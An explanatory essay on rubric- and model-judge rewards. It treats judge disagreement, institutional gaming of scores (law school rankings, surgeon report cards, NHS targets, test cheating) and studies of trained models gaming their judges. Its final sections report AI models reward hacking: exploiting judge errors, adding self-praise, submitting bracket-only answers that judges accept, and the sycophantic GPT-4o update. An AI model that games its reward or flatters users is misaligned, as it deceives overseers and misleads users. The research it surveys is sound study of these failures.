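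That figure excludes two small models that mostly chose whichever answer came second, and it counts a comparison only if each judge gave the same verdict in both orders. When judges chose different winners, only 22% of comparisons qualified. When judges read each pair only once, they agreed on attributes no more often than on winners (76.5% and 76.7%). Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that matter most, such as factual accuracy (64.2%, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness).

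The evidence that priorities differ between judges is stronger. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from different halves of the data and got similar results, but the weights varied considerably between judges, even when all the fits used the same attribute judgments. One version of Google's Gemma weighted instruction-following above correctness, and an older version weighted empathy above correctness. A developer who replaces one judge with another may therefore change the priorities the trained model learns, even if the rubric stays the same.

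Researchers can partly adjust a judge's priorities. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to reference labels, which came from people, other models or benchmarks. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Reweighting beat fine-tuning for all four judges they compared when they used 256 labels from each source, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four when they used all the labels.

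Even after reweighting, the judges disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels. The labels also conflict across datasets, since choosing the wordier answer matches 79% of the labels in one and 27% in another. Steering can bring a judge's choices closer to those of a particular group of people, but a developer has to choose the group, and the judge still picks one winner per pair.

### Spread or only the centre

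A judge that matches the majority may still fail to show how divided people are. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared arguments about a ban on single-use plastics. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Judged by these agreement rates, the model looks like a better annotator than most people. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for replacing human annotators with models, found in simulations that a model following the larger of two groups usually passes, while one following the smaller group rarely does when the larger group dominates.

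The short stories provide a more extreme case. Each pair contained one story by a model trained to reason before answering and one by a model without that training. Readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes, with individuals ranging from 36.7% to 80%. The model judge preferred the reasoning models in 59 of the 60 pairs. Some of this gap is expected, because a judge that always sided with a 55% majority would also look one-sided. But in the 20 pairs from DeepSeek's models, readers leaned towards the model without reasoning training, and the judge still chose the reasoning model's story in 19. It missed both the readers' overall preference and the variation among them, even though its scores had matched people's fairly well on an earlier set of stories.

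Judges also tend to pick a winner about as often when people disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues let their judge call a tie, but it picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and 73.1% of those on which people agreed. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores fell from 0.434 on all answers to 0.277 on the most disputed ones. Some decline is natural, since a disputed answer has no clear human score to match. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes three of that paper's other results, about how similar models' answers are.

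Adding judges doesn't reliably restore the missing variety. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a paper on advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight models predicted human choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

Disagreement among models does carry some information, however. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders. In the studies where coders were more reliable, the models' agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided people, and the models disagreed more with one another on those same texts. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "hard to say" and found them less certain about questions on which human annotators were split. A developer could use such disagreement or uncertainty to flag contested cases for people to examine,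 but neither shows how many people are on each side or what they need.

### One standard or several

Some disagreements have a right answer. Suppose six of ten cooks believe that a slow cooker makes raw kidney beans safe. They are wrong, and a reward that represented both views fairly would teach the model to give some people dangerous advice. Cao and colleagues exclude checkable facts from what they call subjectivity for this reason.

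A single safety standard can also draw on wide agreement. In MultiPref, Wang and colleagues found that annotators' harmlessness judgments were fully consistent on 87% of examples, while on 43% of examples some annotators took opposite sides on helpfulness. Pooling does little damage where everyone agrees. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda result to show that if everyone in a crowd ranks two options the same way, the pooled reward keeps that order. A single standard is also easier to check, and it protects people whom a majority might overlook. A developer may reasonably decide that a model should refuse whenever a substantial minority sees a serious danger, even if most users would rather have the answer.

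The argument for plural standards is strongest when giving one person a different answer leaves no one else worse off. No fact determines how long an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be, so a physicist and a ten-year-old can each have their own. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) distinguishes three versions of pluralism. An "Overton" model sets out the range of reasonable views in one answer, a steerable model adopts the perspective a user asks for, and a distributional model gives different answers in proportion to the views of a population. Each needs a different kind of reward. An Overton model can use an ordinary score for each answer, provided that the judge gives higher scores for breadth. A steerable model needs a score that takes the user's perspective into account, and a distributional model needs a score for a whole set of answers.

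Disagreements about what is safe are the difficult cases. In the MultiPref sample, 16% of disagreements concerned safety, including one over a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejected the idea and the other listed methods. Calling this a safety question doesn't give it a single right answer, and letting each user decide would leave out the pet, which the decision also affects. A developer has to set one rule for everyone, and some people will think it's wrong.

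## How people and institutions adapt to being scored

People may change what they do once a score depends on it, even if they accept the scoring rule. Those who think the rule is wrong may look for a way round it. The best evidence of this reactivity comes from law schools, hospitals and city schools, where a published number could bring in money or lead to someone losing a job. Researchers have only recently begun experiments on people who know a model will judge them.

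### Law schools and their rank

Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, drew on 136 interviews, mostly with administrators and professors, to examine how the *U.S. News* ranking had changed American law schools. Most educators disliked the magazine's methods, but they couldn't ignore a number that applicants, alumni and employers all followed. Espeland and Sauder (2009), in *Rating the rankings*, describe schools responding to a new ranking with anything from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings.

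One cause of these reactions was commensuration, which put schools on a common scale and made small differences between them look important. The other was the self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. In Merton's example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

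If chance ranks one of two equally good law schools several places above the other, applicants with high scores on the Law School Admission Test may prefer it, and its university may give it more money. A few years later, it may actually have stronger students and a bigger budget than the other school.

The ranking's reputation surveys added to this effect. *U.S. News* asked deans, professors, lawyers and judges to rate schools across the country, and these ratings made up 40% of a school's score. Few respondents knew much about more than a handful of the roughly 180 schools. Their ratings tended to move towards the schools' past ranks, so the magazine was partly measuring the effect of its own earlier lists.

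The surveys alone couldn't sustain a lead that arose by chance. Suppose luck puts one school 10 points ahead, and each year's respondents reproduce the previous year's full lead. Because the surveys count for 40% of the score, the school leads by 4 points in the second year and 1.6 in the third. The lead lasts only if test scores, spending and the other measures change too, so the reactions of applicants and universities matter more than the surveys.

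Law schools moved money towards whatever the ranking formula counted. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high LSAT scores, which left less for applicants with low incomes, and sent brochures to people who might fill in the reputation surveys. The ranking also changed people's jobs. Career advisers spent hours tracking down graduates to find out whether they had work, time they could have spent advising current students. Admissions staff felt less free to accept a promising applicant with a poor test score.

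Espeland and Sauder use the word "gaming" for attempts to improve a number without improving the quality it stands for. At the time, the U.S. News law school rankings counted the LSAT scores of full-time students but not part-time ones, and one school considered moving students with low scores to its night programme. If the 40 lowest scorers in a class of 200 move to the evening, the full-time median goes from roughly the 100th-highest score to roughly the 80th-highest. The school would still be teaching the same 200 people, but 40 of them would have to come at night, even if that suited them badly.

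The ranking also did some good by giving applicants with no lawyers in the family an easy way to compare schools, and some of the extra money for career services presumably helped graduates find jobs. Interviews can't show how much of the change the ranking caused, because nearly every accredited school was ranked, which left no unranked group for comparison. But the administrators described specific decisions, many of which make little sense without the ranking.

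The night programme would have worked because the school could choose which students counted. A company that reports how many of its chatbot's users are satisfied might have a similar choice. If it counts only people who reply, it could raise the figure by making complaints harder to send.

### Surgeons and scorecards

Surgeons scored on their patients' death rates can choose which patients count toward the score by declining to operate on some of them. In 1989, New York became the first American state to require public reports on heart surgery. The reports adjust death rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who take difficult cases don't look worse. Between 1989 and 1992, the adjusted death rate after coronary bypass operations fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, and it fell among good, middling and poor performers.

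*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita et al., 2026) reviews this evidence, along with signs that surgeons began avoiding risky patients. In one survey, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally high-risk patient with a torn aorta. The state published results for bypasses but not for torn aortas. Since the patients were equally risky, the difference suggests that the surgeons were worried about the report as well as the patient.

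Cardiologists who perform angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a small balloon, said much the same. *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (2005), by Craig Narins and colleagues, reports the results of an anonymous questionnaire sent to every cardiologist in the state's latest angioplasty report. Of those who replied, 79% agreed that publishing death rates had sometimes influenced whether they treated a patient, 83% agreed that some patients who might benefit may not get the procedure because of the reports, and 85% thought the risk adjustment was too weak to protect doctors who took hard cases.

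The 79% of respondents who agreed said that the scores had affected a decision in certain instances, not that they routinely turned patients away. People with a grievance may also be more likely to answer a survey, and 120 of the 186 cardiologists who received this one replied, according to HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*. But even if everyone who didn't reply would have disagreed, about half of all 186 said that the scores had affected a decision.

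Several studies that Leivaditis and colleagues cite found that high-risk patients were less likely to have blocked arteries opened or bypassed in states with public reports than elsewhere. This is stronger evidence of avoidance than surveys, which record only what doctors say, though some of the procedures these patients missed might not have helped them.

Researchers also disagree about whether the reports saved lives. An adjusted death rate can fall because surgeons improve, because they turn away patients whose risk the formula underestimates, or because hospitals record more of their patients' illnesses. Some regions that kept their reports confidential improved about as much as those that published them. One study in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review that pools earlier studies, found statistically marginal evidence that average mortality rose in New York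 and Pennsylvania. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, describe the evidence as mostly positive but warn that results vary widely between studies.

Some states later left certain very ill patients, such as those in shock after a heart attack, out of the published figures, and doctors became less cautious about treating them. But a survey of cardiologists in several states, described in Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018), found that they still avoided risk after these reforms.

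### Waiting times in England

In 2001, after decades of long waits in Britain's National Health Service, the government began publishing star ratings for English hospitals. It later rated other health organisations too. Each organisation got a single summary score based on about 50 kinds of target. A bad rating was publicly embarrassing, and managers could lose their jobs over it. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning. A shrewd Soviet factory director would beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because planners based each year's target on the previous year's output.

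Reported results improved dramatically. Bevan and Hood set them against patient surveys, audits and inspections:

| Target | Reported improvement | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients leave the department within four hours | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | In 2004/05 the official success rate was 96%, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported a stay under four hours |
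| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% before the ratings; afterwards the worst managed nearly 70% | A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some times to under eight minutes |
| Nobody waits over 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Auditors found reporting errors at 19 of 41 hospital organisations and deliberate misreporting at three |

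Inspectors could detect the ambulance corrections from the distribution of recorded response times. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly past the eight-minute limit. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had moved calls from just above the limit to just below it. Services also defined life-threatening emergencies differently, with some putting fewer than 10% of their calls in that category and others more than half.

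Other tactics technically complied with the rules. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours. To meet a separate target for finding patients a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a hospital's eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision as a result over two years, and probably more.

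Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. One London hospital, by contrast, twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme before the government stepped in. Bevan and Hood feared that such honesty would become rarer as managers saw its consequences for them.

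Later research was more favourable to the targets. A comparison with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such regime, found that the targets shortened English waits for hospital treatment with no apparent decline in other care. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the four-hour emergency target by examining how patients' times bunched just below the limit. They estimated that the target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and reduced deaths by 14%. It also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to order more intensive treatment and admit more people to hospital. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruber and colleagues used differences in crowding and in how ill patients were to find evidence that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had saved lives.

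A target can invite gaming and still do a great deal of good. The emergency target seems to have worked because treating people sooner helps them directly, and most hospitals couldn't meet it with paperwork alone. By contrast, a first appointment at an eye clinic does much less good if the follow-up never happens. Before using a criterion as a reward, a developer could ask whether meeting it helps the reader or only usually accompanies something that does.

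### Cheating on tests in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago held back pupils in certain grades if they scored too low on a standardized test, and put schools on probation if too few of their pupils read at the national level. In California, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, teachers at some improving schools could earn merit pay of up to $25,000.

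Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They looked for two signs together. When a teacher alters answer sheets, scores jump suddenly, and the gain usually vanishes the next year, when the pupils have a different teacher. The sheets may also contain unlikely patterns, such as the same run of correct answers from many pupils who got easier questions wrong. Good teaching can also make scores jump, but it doesn't usually produce matching answers.

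*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the city then used the method to choose classrooms for a closely supervised retest in spring 2002. Officials retested more than 100 classrooms. Scores dropped sharply in those the method had flagged, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers mostly kept their gains. The 4–5% figure is still a minimum, because a teacher who just gives pupils extra time leaves no suspicious answer patterns.

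Cheating in one classroom in twenty is unlikely to explain most of the rise in Chicago's scores, but the rise didn't necessarily mean that children knew more. Jacob found in a separate 2005 study that maths and reading scores rose sharply on the test with consequences, while younger pupils did no better on a state test without them. Teachers also moved time away from science and social studies. But in 2011, Thomas Dee and Jacob found that the No Child Left Behind law, which attached consequences to test results nationwide, improved fourth-graders' maths even on a test with no stakes, though not their reading.

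### Essays marked by software

Software marked students' essays long before modern chatbots. E-rater, from the American testing organisation ETS, measures features such as length, vocabulary, grammar and organisation, then weights them so that its marks resemble those of human readers. Good essays tend to be longer and use rarer words, so this works reasonably well when students are writing for a human reader. But a student who knows about the software can add length and rare words without writing a better essay.

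In a 2001 study, ETS invited people to write essays that its own automated essay scorer, e-rater, would misjudge, and one entrant got the top mark by repeating the same few paragraphs 37 times. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. A commercial marking system gave a BABEL essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6.

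Those results show that software can give nonsense a high mark, but not that students submit nonsense. ETS has used a human reader alongside e-rater in its graduate admissions test, and in 2018 its researchers described a filter for detecting BABEL essays. But students do sometimes work out what a system rewards. In 2020, *The Verge* reported on a 12-year-old whose online history answers received marks within seconds. He first scored 50%, and he and his mother guessed that the software was scanning for keywords. He began writing two proper sentences followed by a list of every word that might be relevant, and scored 100%.

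Software marking also has benefits. In a 2016 classroom experiment reported by Joshua Wilson and Amanda Czik, some students received automated feedback as well as their teacher's. Teachers devoted more of their own comments to ideas and organisation for these students, who were also more willing to keep revising, though their final drafts were no better. A modern language model would probably reject a list of keywords, but students could still adapt to subtler biases, such as higher scores for long answers.

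### Writing for an AI assessor

Job applicants usually get one attempt and no explanation, so they have to rely on what they imagine the assessor wants. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when they believe an AI will assess them, because they think AI particularly values analytical qualities. The research included twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025).

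Applicants who believed that machines prefer logic would hide their warmth even from a company whose model rewards it. The company would then learn less about its applicants and might hire different people, even if the model scored every application exactly as a human would.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied paid work instead of self-description. In November 2024, they had 208 Americans write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told some workers that a human graduate would judge whether the captions were interesting, effortful and accurate, and told the others that ChatGPT would. A caption in the top 30% for its image earned a $1 bonus. Workers competed only against others with the same kind of judge, so expecting a more lenient judge gave them no reason to behave differently.

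Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, but spent less time on each (85 seconds compared with 94). For captions of the same length, theirs were worse by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations, whether doctoral students or GPT-4o graded them. They also seemed nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, based mainly on how often they pasted text. Outside help doesn't explain the lower quality, since captions written with it tended to be better.

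The assessor changed how much people wrote, so comparing captions of equal length means comparing somewhat different kinds of worker. The quality result therefore shows that the extra length brought less quality than one would expect, not that the captions were worse overall. Grading everything with the model took a day of programming with ChatGPT and cost $11.67, compared with $6,480 for three graduate students, who needed an average of 54 hours each.

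These findings bear on people who write reference answers, criteria or feedback for AI training, if a model checks their work and their pay depends on the result. They may write more but less carefully, or have another model write for them. Almog and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of workers on a summarizing task had used a language model. If people writing training material do the same, some of the "human" judgment in a reward would come from a machine even before the judge model scores anything.

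### Replies that train a model

No published study appears to have measured whether chatbot users change their replies because a judge reads them for training. The simulated users in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Kongsilp couldn't react to being scored unless programmed to. Cursor trains on the behaviour of real programmers, but its published account doesn't compare users who know this with users who don't.

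*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) provides the closest evidence. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Across five experiments, people who thought their decisions would train an AI were more likely to refuse unfair offers, even though refusing cost them money. They did this whether or not they stood to gain from a fairer AI later.

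Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the sums were between $1 and $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. The change also persisted after the researchers told participants that their choices no longer trained anything. People may therefore keep acting as teachers after the training ends, which would make it hard to collect natural replies from users who once knew about it.

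Refusing a few dollars in the ultimatum game is very different from telling a chatbot that a letter sounds rude. The game gives players two clear options, and most people agree about which splits are fair. A chatbot user can complain, exaggerate, explain, thank the model out of politeness or leave, and no one knows which responses would become more common if users knew that a model could learn from them. Some might write fuller corrections, while others might stop replying to protect their privacy.

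On the three-valued scale, exaggerating a complaint would not change the reward, which is already −1. But someone who was fairly satisfied and wanted shorter answers in future could change the reward from +1 to −1 by pretending to be unhappy.

Law schools, hospitals and schools also have more at stake in their scores than chatbot users do. A law school dean loses applicants when the school's rank falls, but nothing happens to a tenant whose reply to a chatbot a judge scores as negative. Most users therefore have little reason to learn how the scoring works. They have more reason when a model adapts to them personally, or when they belong to a group with a shared cause that wants to change the model's answers for everyone.

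Researchers could tell half of a group of users that a judge scores their replies, give both halves the same answers, and compare what the two halves write.

### When people adopt the score as their own aim

A dean who moves students to the night programme knows that the school hasn't become any better. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about people who lose sight of the difference between improving a score and improving what it is meant to measure, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions by the simplified version instead. A person might buy a fitness tracker to feel healthier and end up caring about steps, even on days when swimming or sleep would do them more good.

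Nguyen developed the idea in academic papers and then, for a wider audience, in *The Score* (2026), a book about why scoring is so enjoyable in games and so often deadening at work. People choose most of their games and can stop caring about the points when the game ends. A climber can spend an hour caring only about reaching the top, for the sake of the absorbing struggle, and then go home. Grade averages and workplace targets are much harder to walk away from, and other people designed them for their own purposes.

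According to Nguyen, people who let a score define their values lose the chance to adjust those values to their own lives. Someone who cares about being a good lawyer has to work out what that means, and experience may change the answer. Law school applicants once had more reason to ask what sort of lawyer they wanted to be before choosing a school. A ranking gives everyone the same ready-made answer, and an applicant who accepts it may never ask that question.

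A sceptic can reply that nobody invents their values alone. Parents, religions and professions also give people simple goals, and adopting one can be an improvement. A step count may help someone who has always meant to exercise but never has, and a hospital manager who comes to care about waiting times for their own sake may do more for patients than one who wants an easy job. Nguyen accepts that large institutions need simple shared measures to coordinate. The disagreement is mainly over how often people let those measures replace their own judgment, and whether they are worse off when they do.

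There is little evidence on whether people adopt a score as an ideal, which is what capture means here. Ordinary pressure can produce the same behaviour, and many of the people who changed their conduct the most had clearly not adopted the score as an ideal. Law school administrators complained about the ranking while working to improve their place in it. A Chicago teacher who altered answer sheets is unlikely to have believed that this was education. To show capture, a researcher would need to find people who keep pursuing a number after it has stopped benefiting them, and who neglect something they used to care about as a result.

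The people who build a chatbot are more likely to adapt to its scoring than ordinary users, because they see the judge's scores every day and users never do. A doctor who joins a project to describe good medical advice might begin with a sense of when to reassure a patient and when to frighten one. After months of writing criteria that a judge can mark True or False, the doctor might come to think of good advice as whatever meets the criteria, and would then be less likely to notice what they leave out.

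## How a trained model adapts to its judge

A model can adapt to a rubric in a day or two of training, much faster than the people who write it, and it doesn't have to understand the criteria. Training reinforces high-scoring answers whether the score came from their quality or from a weakness in the scoring. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

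*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of reward hacking. The judge may misapply the rubric and give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important. A more accurate judge should help with the first problem, but it can't add the missing criteria.

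### When the judge misapplies the rubric

The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained separate Qwen2.5-7B models on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric, and a judge marked every criterion as met or unmet. In each subject, they trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, and kept everything else the same. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the resulting answers against the same rubrics but were not used in training. In a test before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

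With the weak judge, the reward kept rising almost to the end of training, but the reference judges' scores for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first half and then stopped improving. To see what the extra reward consisted of, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated every 25 steps what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, by weight, all three reference judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

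The weak judge's reward kept climbing while the reference scores stood still, so the number of mistaken credits must have been growing. The rising share of mistaken credits doesn't prove on its own that the model was getting better at fooling the judge. Once a model stops improving, few of its new credits can be genuine, so mistaken ones make up more of the total even if their number stays the same.

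Scores on HealthBench, the medical test, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316. The researchers also repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger models scored better with the reference judges, but the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

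Language models then sorted 53,447 mistaken credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer gave only some of them, such as a painkiller's dose but not its daily maximum. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, or stated without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related point in place of the specific one, such as a remark about upset stomachs where the criterion required a warning about bleeding. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Training seems to have made the judge's ordinary mistakes more frequent rather than producing a new kind.

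The reference judges can also be wrong. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. In medicine, the reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on a measure that combines accuracy on passes and fails, while the strong training judge scored 80.2 and the weak one scored 76.3. The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the reference judges did, so some of the 15% to 21% may be the reference judges' own errors, though requiring all three to agree makes this less likely. The researchers ran each of the four main set-ups only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

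### A stopping signal without a judge

Using three leading models to check every stage of training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the trained model's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric in view. For an answer o to prompt x with rubric C, the gap is the average of

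$$\frac{1}{|o|}\bigl[\log p(o\mid x)-\log p(o\mid x,C)\bigr]$$

where |o| is the answer's length in tokens. The average is normally negative, since the rubric makes answers written to satisfy it more probable. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

Those answers made a good target because even the untrained model, with the rubric in its instructions, scored 0.75 with the reference judges in medicine. This was about twice the highest score the weakly judged model reached without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of theirs. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training, but not the weak judge's own reward, which showed no sign of a problem.

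The signal works only for the first kind of failure. If a painkiller rubric omits the warning about kidney disease, a model can close the gap and still never give that warning.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for omissions, the researchers took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's. When the three reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

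| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. When a language model classified 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

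After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for content, up from 27.6%, while its rate of avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more content criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was no higher. The model apparently made more mistakes mainly because its answers contained more claims.

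The judges without rubrics still had instructions to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to rate a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, accurate answer. Judges asked only to choose the better answer might have objected less to the length. The explanation based on the rubrics' weights also rests only on a correlation, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with more weight on avoiding faults. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

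The overall rating fell more than twice as far with the weak judge as with the stronger one in medicine, and about five times as far in science. Replacing a weak judge is therefore worthwhile even when the rubric has gaps, but in these runs the model trained with the stronger judge still rated below the untrained model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward from real users can also leave out something important. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

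The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

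Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It later promised to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the figures look good.

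Like the cook's thanks for the unsafe bean recipe, a thumbs-up records how an answer seemed at the time. The trial with users was unlikely to expose this weakness because it relied partly on the same reactions as the reward. The testers' impressions came from a different source, but they were vague, and OpenAI had to weigh them against favourable numbers. How much the thumbs data contributed remains uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, blamed a combination of changes, and reported no experiment that removed only that reward.

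### Which flaws a model finds

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases one at a time, raising a judge's rubric score by 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset.

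In six of the eight settings, the model learned to produce the feature, and its total reward rose while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction dataset and the format in HealthBench. The model may have produced these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

The researchers also measured how the features related to good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature was more common in answers with good rubric scores, and one below 1 means it was less common.

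| Feature and dataset | Early odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Blessings, HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words, HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Models learned features sooner when those features often accompanied good answers, perhaps because ordinary training was already making them more common. Six runs are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that models are most likely to learn a bias early when it resembles a sign of competence.

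Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. The model that learned it on HealthBench scored 36.1 there, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained one. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, several of the hacked models did about as well as before. Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University suspect that the test's judge was biased toward the same features. Most real judges have subtler flaws than a 0.5 bonus for a single feature, so the experiment is better evidence of how exploitation can develop than of how often it does.

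Training can reinforce a trick that fools the judge only if the model happens to produce it and the judge then accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies this with judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept an answer consisting only of an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each trick, the paper multiplies how often the model produces it by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 of the main runs where a trick took hold, the first to do so had the highest product. In only six of those runs was it also the trick that the judge accepted most often.

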